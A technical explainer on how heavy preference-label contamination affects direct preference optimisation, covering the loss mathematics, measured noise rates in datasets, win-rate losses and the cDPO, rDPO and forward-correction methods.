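# Direct preference optimisation under heavy label contamination, and how to test claims of robustness

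## What is direct preference optimisation, and what counts as a wrong label?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Its training data consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. RLHF first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the pairs. It then uses reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-scoring answers. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

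The labels come from people or other AI systems, and some are wrong. Contamination is heavy when about 30 per cent or more of the pairs, but fewer than half, have their two labels swapped. Researchers usually measure the damage with a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge (a person or a model) prefers the trained model's response to a stated opponent's. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and most experiments on wrong labels have used models of 12 billion or fewer, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

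### From a preference to a loss

DPO starts from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

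A reward gap of 0 gives each response a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. So even a careful annotator will sometimes pick the response with the lower reward, most often when the rewards are close.

Chasing reward alone can pull a model a long way from sensible text, so RLHF holds it near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The RLHF objective adds up reward and subtracts a charge for distance from the reference:

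$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved, and β sets the price of moving. As Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, puts it in his course on RLHF, a large β keeps the model close to the reference and a small one leaves it free to deviate. The objective has an exact solution:

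$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Call the preferred response $y_w$, the rejected one $y_l$ and the model in training $\pi_\theta$, and let $h(y)$ stand for the log-probability of a response under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under the reference model.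 The remaining difference is the margin $g$:

$$g = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

The margin $g$ is positive when training has moved the model more towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one, which means the model agrees with the label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the observed label has probability $\sigma(g)$, and the DPO loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(g)$ over all pairs.

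How hard does one pair push on the model? The derivative of $\log \sigma(g)$ with respect to $g$ is $1 - \sigma(g)$, which equals $\sigma(-g)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-g)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(-g)$, is the gradient weight. When training begins from the reference model, every margin is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair the model already ranks as labelled, with a margin of 2, has a weight of about 0.12. At a margin of −2 the weight is about 0.88, and it approaches 1 as the margin becomes more negative. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs the model ranks against their labels. Rafailov and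 colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate.

Here, "wrong" means that the model disagrees with the label, whether or not the label is correct. Suppose the model has learned from thousands of sound pairs that a relevant answer beats an evasive one, and is then trained on a pair with the labels swapped. Its margin on that pair is negative, so the weight is high and the bad label has a large effect on the update. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, describe this as the way DPO's weighting can amplify noise. However, a difficult pair with a correct label also has a negative margin, and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

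### What a random flip does to the data

The simplest model of a wrong label is a coin toss. Each pair has its labels swapped with probability ε, the flip rate, independently of the prompt and of both responses. Let $P$ be the probability that $y_1$ wins when nobody tampers with the labels. After flipping, $y_1$ carries the "preferred" label either because it won and kept the label or because it lost and gained it:

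$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Liang and colleagues reach the same expression and prove that the minimiser of DPO's expected loss reproduces $P_\varepsilon$ rather than $P$. If 80 per cent of clean labels would favour a response, its share falls to 62 per cent when 30 per cent of labels are flipped, 56 per cent when 40 per cent are flipped, and 53 per cent when 45 per cent are flipped. The better response still wins on average, but at a flip rate of 40 per cent its lead over an even split is a fifth of its clean size, so working out which of two responses people favour takes at least 25 times as many independent labels.

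At ε = 0.5 the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is zero. Every label is then a fair coin toss regardless of the responses, so no amount of data and no choice of loss can recover anything about people's preferences. Above one half the factor is negative. At a flip rate of 60 per cent, a response that people prefer 80 per cent of the time wins only 44 per cent of the labels, and a method that trusts the majority label learns the opposite of what people want. Such labels are informative only to someone who knows from another source that most of them are flipped. The data alone cannot show this, because a dataset with 40 per cent flips looks exactly like one in which every underlying preference is reversed and 60 per cent of labels are flipped. Definitions of contamination therefore tend to require a flip rate below one half, as does the one in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust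 Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025).

Papers define clean labels differently, which changes the noise rates they report. Liang and colleagues treat any label drawn from the Bradley–Terry model as clean, even when the lower-reward response wins, and count only the flips added afterwards as noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, choose a "gold" reward model and count every label that contradicts its ranking as noise. One of their noise types is Bradley–Terry with an adjustable temperature. At a temperature of 1, which gives the standard formula, they find between 20 and 25 per cent noise for summaries of Reddit posts and just under 30 per cent for dialogue, so even an annotator who followed Bradley–Terry exactly would produce that much noise by their definition. A reported noise rate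 of 30 per cent can therefore mean serious mislabelling in one paper and ordinary human variability in another.

### Slips, ties, disagreements and sabotage

A swapped label presupposes a right one, and a good deal of what researchers call noise has none.

The clearest case of a wrong label is a slip by the annotator. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human choices between assistant replies. A user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks what else the assistant would recommend. The reply labelled preferred keeps talking about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Almost anyone who looked again would reverse the label, so there is a correct label to recover.

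A near tie is different because the two rewards are almost equal, so the label was close to a coin toss from the start and flipping it changes little. Ties are common. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), human annotators treated 30.9 per cent of pairs as equal when they ranked responses, and 40.8 per cent when they rated them. A form that offers only two choices records all of these as firm preferences. Yeh and colleagues raise the same problem with pairs in which both replies are harmful or false, because the annotator still has to pick one. Sometimes the annotator has no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one person who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

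People can also disagree for good reasons. One reader may want a direct answer, while another wants a clarifying question first. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing in mental health, attributes the disagreement it documents to the experts' differing frameworks and norms. A majority vote among such people shows what most of them prefer, but the outvoted minority has made no mistake. The vote also discards the size of the majority. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, note that standard DPO treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability and explicitly assumes that every comparison has a "latent true preference". That preference can be a tie, in which case they drop the pair from training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward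 from Preferences* (2026) uses "error" only for outright contradictions, such as a preferred response graded "normal" when the rejected one is graded "good".

When someone corrupts labels deliberately, there is again a true label, because the person who reverses it knows what it was. But the coin-toss model fits badly, because a saboteur can choose which pairs to reverse. They might reverse every pair on one important topic while the overall flip rate stays small.

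Of these four, only slips and sabotage replace a correct label with a wrong one, and only slips look much like random flips. Slips may also account for only a small part of the visible conflict. Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which their relabellers disagreed and attributed 37 per cent to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29 per cent to different criteria, 28 per cent to subjective questions and 2 per cent to mislabelling. They had selected those pairs for disagreement, which favours the subjective causes, so the 2 per cent is not an estimate of mislabelling in the whole dataset.

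### How many labels are wrong in real data?

There is no record of true preferences to check a dataset against, so every published error rate measures how often the labels conflict with some other standard, and these standards vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, software that flags examples whose label conflicts with a trained model's predictions. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) comes from robotics, where a simulator supplies a reward to compare the labels with.

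| Labels | Yardstick | Share in conflict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions | A "ground truth" such as experts' choices | 19–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges, five datasets | Not stated row by row | 15% to about 41% | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward models, four datasets | Not stated row by row | 21–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| Anthropic-HH, 160 pairs | Majority of three lab members | 25% | Yeh and colleagues |
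| Anthropic-HH, 321,600 samples | Cleanlab flags | 39% | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | Cleanlab flags | 48% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by a language model | Cleanlab flags | 6% | Pan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled by people and models | Cleanlab flags | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |
| PRISM, scores out of 100 | The same person's score for near-identical content | 20% | Ghafouri and colleagues |
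| Two simulated robot-hand datasets | The simulator's reward | 55% and 60% | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* |

Gao and colleagues took their figures from earlier papers, and the range of roughly 15 to 42 per cent covers several kinds of labeller. Reward models and AI judges are usually scored against the human labels in the dataset. If the figures for them were measured this way, the "noise" is how often they disagree with those labels, some of which may themselves be mistakes or choices between nearly equal responses.

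The relabelling by Yeh and colleagues comes closest to a flip rate for human data. Three members of their laboratory reviewed 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, and the majority preferred the response labelled as rejected in 25 per cent of them. They judged both responses bad in another 25 per cent, so at most half of the original labels were clearly confirmed. Sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. The relabellers also agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss's κ of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of their disagreements with the original labels must reflect differences in taste.

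Pan and colleagues report 39 per cent for the same dataset, but I don't take this as evidence that the labels are worse than Yeh and colleagues found.

Pan and colleagues' method scores single responses, not pairs, and the 321,600 samples are about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues count in their version of the data. If each response was entered separately, the software had to predict whether it was preferred without seeing the alternative. A mediocre response that was preferred to a worse one would then look mislabelled. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples as only potentially noisy.

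The same caution applies whenever a reward model is used to check labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes earlier work that found many pairs in which a reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one, and calls each a "possible mis-label". The label may be wrong, but the reward model may be wrong instead, particularly if its own training data had similar errors. When the two scores are nearly equal, their order is weak evidence about which response is better.

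Checking whether people agree with themselves does not require an outside authority. Ghafouri and colleagues took 683 cases from PRISM in which one annotator had scored near-identical content twice, and found that the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 per cent of them. The share was 36 per cent in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, but four of its seven prompt pairs differed enough in meaning that one prompt deserved a higher score. A score can change by 15 points without changing which of two responses scores higher, so neither figure is a flip rate.

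The robotics figures of 55 and 60 per cent are a rare report of real human labels with error rates above one half. If the errors were random flips, the annotators would have chosen the worse movement more often than the better one. But they may equally have judged the robot's movements by something other than the simulator's reward, in which case the figures measure a mismatch between their criteria and that reward.

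Because the true error rate is unknown, most experiments treat an existing dataset as clean and swap a chosen fraction of its labels. The resulting error rate is lower than the sum of the original rate and the swapped fraction, because swapping a label that was already wrong corrects it. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong at random, swapping 30 per cent would leave 40 per cent wrong, and swapping 40 per cent would leave 45 per cent wrong.

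## How much does ordinary DPO lose as more labels are flipped?

Ordinary DPO's win rate falls slowly at first as more labels are flipped, then quickly, and much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Gao and colleagues found that adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points while the noise stayed below 30 per cent. Beyond 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

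### The margin shrinks but keeps its sign

Suppose first that labels are unlimited. DPO then fits the margin that matches the diluted share of labels, which is $(1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$ for a response that people prefer with probability $p$:

$$g_\varepsilon = \log\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon-(1-2\varepsilon)p}$$

For $p = 0.9$ and ε = 0.4, the share is 0.58, so the fitted margin falls from 2.20 to 0.32, about a seventh of its clean size. The margin is still positive, so the model still learns which response is better. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 means that training has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 3.5 billion. A margin of 0.32 multiplies them by only about 25, so the contaminated model stays much closer to its reference.

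Random label flips shrink the margins of clear preferences the most. With clean labels, the margin for a response that everyone prefers has no finite limit, because DPO can always lower its loss by widening it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random, the margin can't exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 0.41 at a flip rate of 40 per cent. At that rate, a preference of 99 to 1 gives a margin of 0.40, only slightly more than the 0.32 for a preference of 9 to 1. With clean labels, the margins are 4.60 and 2.20.

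Because the shrinkage is uneven, the diluted labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, if three responses have rewards spaced 2.20 apart, the labels at ε = 0.4 imply a margin of 0.32 for each neighbouring pair. Under the model these margins add, so the best and worst responses should differ by about 0.65, but the labels for that pair imply only 0.40. DPO cannot match all three margins, though it still ranks the responses correctly if every pair is compared equally often.

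### What contamination costs in data

Real datasets are finite, and here flips do more damage. Score each label +1 if it favours a given response and −1 if it doesn't. The average of $n$ clean labels is close to $2p-1$, with a chance error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the preference is nearly even. Flips multiply $2p-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave the chance error as large as before. To restore the ratio between the two, $n$ has to grow by a factor of

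$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

| Flip rate | Fitted margin when $p$ = 0.9 | Largest possible margin | Pairs needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | no limit | 1× |
| 10% | 1.52 | 2.20 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 25× |
| 45% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 100× |

By this measure, 20,000 pairs with 40 per cent flips are worth about 800 clean ones. The last column is a minimum, because flips do more relative harm when a preference is lopsided and clean labels are unusually consistent. At ε = 0.4, estimating $p = 0.9$ as precisely as with clean labels takes about 68 times as many labels. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ also appears in the error bound for rDPO, a version of DPO corrected for a known flip rate.

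A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) separates the two effects. It represented people's preferences as a known list of weights on features and fitted DPO's loss to randomly flipped comparisons. The error in the fitted weights, relative to their true size, rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.36, 0.56, 0.73 and 0.87 as the flip rate went from 10 to 40 per cent. Much of this error came from weights that were too small. The direction of the weights, which determines how the model ranks responses, had no systematic bias but became less precise. On average it was 22 degrees from the truth, compared with 9 degrees with clean labels. Corrections can restore the size of the weights, but none that Luo and colleagues tested improved the direction by more than a fraction of a degree, because they can't replace the information that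 random flips destroy.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) arrived at the same factor for a simplified language model as counting labels on a single pair gives. This wasn't obvious in advance, because a language model pools evidence across many prompts and so might need less extra data. They also analysed the model after a limited number of training steps, whereas most theory describes the minimum of the loss.

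In their setup, prompts form two clusters in the network's internal representation, and each cluster has its own correct one-token answer. All pairs have equal gradient weight at the first step, so the first update depends only on the average position of the prompts labelled one way and the average of those labelled the other. Random flips bring these averages closer together by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, but the line between them keeps its direction apart from sampling error. A short training run hardly turns the model away from that direction. Im and Li prove that the share of new pairs ranked wrongly stays close to zero, provided that the clusters are far enough apart and

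$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster and $C$ depends on how far apart the clusters are. Rearranged, the condition requires $N$ to grow at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithms. This is the amount of data that the proof needs, and a model might manage with less. Close to ε = 0.5 the error rises roughly in a straight line towards one half. The theory thus predicts a curve that is flat for a while and then falls.

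Im and Li saw this pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no style questions from Anthropic, averaging ten runs at each flip rate. Accuracy declined at a lower flip rate for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for a behaviour whose two classes of prompt were further apart in the model's representation. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the classes better and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst. However, Im and Li measured how often the model ranked two short answers correctly, and a model can do that well without writing good answers of its own.

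### How much win rate DPO loses

Gao and colleagues ran the early controlled experiment on written output. They used two gold reward models with 11 billion parameters each, one for summarising Reddit posts and one for helpful dialogue. T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they paired the responses at random. They labelled the pairs with error rates from 5 to 50 per cent, using random flips, the adjustable Bradley–Terry noise (which they call stochastic) and Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each reward before the rewards are compared.

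They trained T5-Large with DPO 5 to 10 times on each set of labels, using different random seeds. They then used the reward model to judge the trained model's responses against its responses before DPO. The same reward model had produced the labels, so without added noise the labels matched its judgements perfectly, which human labels never do. The experiment isolates the effect of noise very well, but the win rates don't show how much people would like the responses.

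The win rate fell slowly as noise rose to 30 per cent, and steeply once noise passed 40 per cent. At 45 per cent noise it was still above 50 per cent on both tasks, so DPO improved the model even when the labels were only slightly better than chance. At 50 per cent noise the win rate dropped below 50 per cent, so training made the model worse.

Ordinary DPO loses performance slowly at low flip rates and faster near 50 per cent, as expected from the amount of signal left. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10 per cent removes a fifth of the signal, which a large dataset can tolerate, but raising it from 40 to 50 per cent removes all that remains.

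The paper's best-known number comes from its abstract, which says that a 10-point increase in noise "can lead to 30 pp drop in the alignment performance". The abstract doesn't mention that this applies only above 40 per cent noise. The tested rates stop at 50 per cent, so a 10-point increase from 40 ends with labels that contain no information. Quoting the figure as DPO's general sensitivity to noise overstates the loss at ordinary error rates by a factor of three or more.

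Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of the three types of noise at the same rate. This is surprising, because stochastic and Gaussian errors fall mostly on near ties, where a wrong label should matter less. The way they set the noise rate may explain part of this result. They needed a temperature of 3.9 to reach 40 per cent stochastic noise on the summaries, compared with 0.9 for 20 per cent, and at that temperature the labels are close to random even for fairly clear preferences. The similarity doesn't extend to every kind of error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's performance falls rapidly when the chance of a flip depends on the pair.

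Later experiments also show a gradual loss at lower flip rates. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and compared it with DPO trained on clean labels, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no loss. The win rate was 45.9 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 41.7 with 20 and 34.5 with 30. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a DPO win rate of 58.7 per cent with clean labels, then 56.2, 47.6 and 42.1 at the same flip rates. Both experiments show a loss of about 16 percentage points when 30 per cent of labels are flipped. Liang and colleagues report a drop of up to 14.4 per cent at a flip rate of 20 per cent. The opponents and judges differ between experiments, so only the changes within each experiment are comparable.

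The model's ability to rank responses declined much less than its win rate. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, accuracy on clean held-out pairs fell from 66.7 per cent with no flips to 65.3 per cent with 30 per cent of labels flipped, while the win rate fell by more than 15 points. One would expect this if the margins shrink but keep their signs. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor way to detect the damage.

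Some of the lost win rate may come from slower training. Flips shrink the average early update by the same factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, so the model makes less progress in a fixed number of steps. Luo and colleagues' model scored 41.7 per cent against the clean-label opponent after two passes through data with 20 per cent flips, compared with only 37.8 per cent after one pass through clean data.

### Does longer training help or hurt?

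Longer training can also make the model memorise the wrong labels. The margin of 0.32 in the unlimited-data case assumes many labels for the same choice, but most datasets have one label per pair. A large enough network can keep lowering its loss by making the margin positive on every training pair, including the flipped ones.

The gradient weights encourage the model to fit flipped labels. Suppose everyone agrees about which responses are better, and the model has a margin of 2 in the right direction on every pair. Each flipped pair then has a weight of 0.88, against 0.12 for a correctly labelled pair, so at a flip rate of 40 per cent the flipped pairs supply about 83 per cent of the total weight. On features that many pairs share, such as whether an answer is relevant, the correct and flipped pairs push in opposite directions and balance at a margin of 0.41. A feature that only one pair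 has, such as an odd phrase in one response, has no opposing push, so the model can use it to fit the wrong label. Each further epoch (a complete pass through the data) repeats the pair with the same wrong label.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation comes late. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through five epochs of DPO. Before overfitting, training rarely changed which response in a pair the model ranked higher, and mostly widened the gap on pairs it already ranked as labelled. If the same is true of flipped pairs, the model should leave many of them unlearned early in training.

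Experiments with deliberately flipped labels disagree about whether extra epochs hurt DPO. Liang and colleagues found that with 20 or 40 per cent of labels flipped, DPO was generally worse after its second and third epochs than after its first, as would be expected if the model were memorising the wrong labels. But Luo and colleagues found that a second epoch helped at every flip rate they tested. It raised the win rate by about 12 points on clean labels and by about 8 points, from 26.4 to 34.5, with 30 per cent flipped. They trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which may have left their model less room to memorise. They also stopped at 30 per cent flips and two epochs. A number of epochs that is safe in one setup may therefore be too many in another.

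Stopping training early requires a signal for when to stop, usually the loss on held-out pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that this loss picks the wrong checkpoint for DPO, because higher held-out loss went with higher win rates. Comparing responses from several checkpoints avoids this problem but requires generating and judging those responses.

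### Regularisation, filtering and more data

Gao and colleagues tried to limit the damage by regularising more strongly, first with a larger β and then with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A larger β generally didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate. More dropout did significant harm. A larger β probably didn't help because, according to the dilution formula, flips already keep the model too close to its reference, and a larger β holds it closer still.

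Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise. The filter dropped pairs whose confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but improved the win rate at every noise rate for stochastic and Gaussian noise. Those errors are concentrated in close calls, which the filter removes. Random flips are just as common among clear preferences, so filtering left the random noise rate unchanged and didn't help. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data, and performance fell for all three types of noise.

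The filter's confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels. Practitioners don't have such a model, and if they did, they could simply relabel the data. The experiment shows that removing close calls is worthwhile if one can identify them, but not how well an imperfect reward model would identify them.

The remaining option is to collect more labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much this helps, using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters rather than DPO. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. The smaller models trained on these comparisons for one epoch and then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt. The highest true reward reached by this selection grew as a constant plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$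 is the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test for the two smaller model sizes with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6 per cent of the labels differ from the noiseless ones. The same formula still fitted, though a little less closely. For the smallest model, it explained 95 per cent of the variation, down from 99 per cent. They suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clean. A good fit shows only that reward keeps growing in the same way, not how much the noise reduced it at a given dataset size.

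If the formula also held for coin-toss flips and for DPO, which nobody has shown, heavy contamination would do less harm than the factor of 25 suggests. Cutting 300,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 12,000 lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 3.55 to 3.06. But regaining that 0.49 would take 25 times as many labels. The noise in this experiment was also milder than coin-toss flips at the same rate, since Bradley–Terry errors fall mainly on pairs whose rewards are close. The reward models also trained for a single epoch, so they trained on each wrong label only once.

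## Which corrections work from a known flip rate?

Anyone who knows the flip rate ε can try to undo the dilution by changing the loss. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced robust DPO (rDPO). Most later work starts from these two methods. Both take ε as an input and leave the data unchanged, but at the same ε they change DPO in opposite directions.

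### The same term with opposite signs

Write $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ for DPO's loss on a pair with margin $g$. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the margin, so the swapped pair has loss $\ell(-g)$. cDPO takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)$$

This amounts to replacing the hard label with a soft one, which says that the preferred response is better with probability $1-\varepsilon$.

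rDPO starts from a different requirement. Its loss $\hat\ell$, averaged over the random flips, must equal the loss that DPO would have had on the clean label. That gives one equation for each order of the two responses:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-g) = \ell(g), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-g) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(g) = \ell(-g)$$

Solving them for $\hat\ell(g)$ gives

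$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues used this construction for classifiers in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), and Chowdhury and colleagues adapted it to preference pairs.

Since $\ell(-g) = \ell(g) + g$, both losses reduce to DPO plus a linear term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(g) + \varepsilon g, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(g) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\, g$$

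DPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(-g)$. The linear terms change it to $\sigma(-g) - \varepsilon$ in cDPO and $\sigma(-g) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ in rDPO. At ε = 0.4, the three weights compare as follows.

| Margin $g$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 2.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.39 | 2.01 |

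cDPO stops pushing at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, here 0.41, and pulls the margin back if it goes higher. rDPO's weight never falls below $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is 2 at this flip rate. Its loss has no floor either, because the linear term keeps falling as the margin grows.

rDPO gives every pair a weight between 2 and 3, so it treats all pairs almost alike, which removes much of DPO's bias towards flipped pairs. For the model with a margin of 2 in the right direction on every pair, the flipped pairs' share of the total weight falls from 83 per cent under DPO to about 48 per cent under rDPO. Because this is less than half, the net push on features that many pairs share is in the right direction.

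At the start of training, every margin is 0 and the three methods have constant weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 2.5, so they push the model in the same direction. With plain gradient descent, rDPO's first step is five times as long as DPO's. Chowdhury and colleagues credit these larger weights with rDPO's faster progress in their experiments. A higher learning rate would give DPO the same early speed. The difference may also disappear under AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. AdamW is the default optimiser in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation of DPO.

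### What each method learns from unlimited labels

All three methods can be read as assigning a target number to each response. DPO's target is 1 for the response labelled preferred and 0 for the other. At ε = 0.4, cDPO's targets are 0.6 and 0.4, and rDPO's are 3 and −2, which are not probabilities. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) proves the general result for classifiers, that correcting the loss under symmetric flips is the same as label smoothing (the classifier's version of cDPO) with a negative smoothing rate.

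The odd targets make sense once they are averaged over many labels. If people prefer a response with probability 0.9, then it wins 58 per cent of the labels after 40 per cent of them flip. The averages are

$$\text{DPO: } 0.58 \qquad \text{cDPO: } 0.58 \times 0.6 + 0.42 \times 0.4 = 0.516 \qquad \text{rDPO: } 0.58 \times 3 - 0.42 \times 2 = 0.9$$

rDPO recovers the clean preference. cDPO ends up further from it than DPO does, because the flips have already diluted the labels once and the soft targets dilute them again. Its fitted margin is 0.06, against 0.32 for DPO and 2.20 for rDPO. Used on the kind of noise it assumes, with plenty of data, cDPO makes the shrinkage worse.

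One reason to use cDPO is that most datasets have one label per pair, and its soft target is a reasonable belief about a single pair. If people agree about which response is better, and nothing else favours either one, a label that is wrong 40 per cent of the time leaves a 60 per cent chance that the labelled response is better. At this flip rate, a model that can memorise individual pairs will stop at a margin of 0.41 under cDPO. Under rDPO, it will push every margin towards infinity, including those of the flipped pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, and rely on correct pairs outnumbering flipped ones.

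*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) compares label correction with label smoothing for classifiers that memorise their training data. When each example has few labels, there is a substantial chance that most of them are wrong, in which case memorising the corrected label does more harm than memorising the smoothed one. The paper therefore describes label smoothing as the safe choice for such data. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, collecting a few more labels helps little, because the majority of five labels is still wrong 32 per cent of the time.

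### A correction without negative targets

There is another way to use a known ε. Instead of changing the targets, it puts the flips into the model's prediction and asks how probable the observed label is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)\big]$$

Researchers who study classifiers call this forward correction and call rDPO's approach backward correction. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the forward loss before rDPO and show that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on it. The forward loss is biased, in that its average over flips does not equal the clean DPO loss, and they set it aside for that reason. It can still give the right answer. With unlimited labels, it reaches its minimum when the bracket equals 0.58, which happens only when $\sigma(g) = 0.9$. It therefore recovers the same preference as rDPO. It is also bounded below and gives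 a pair almost no weight when the margin is very negative.

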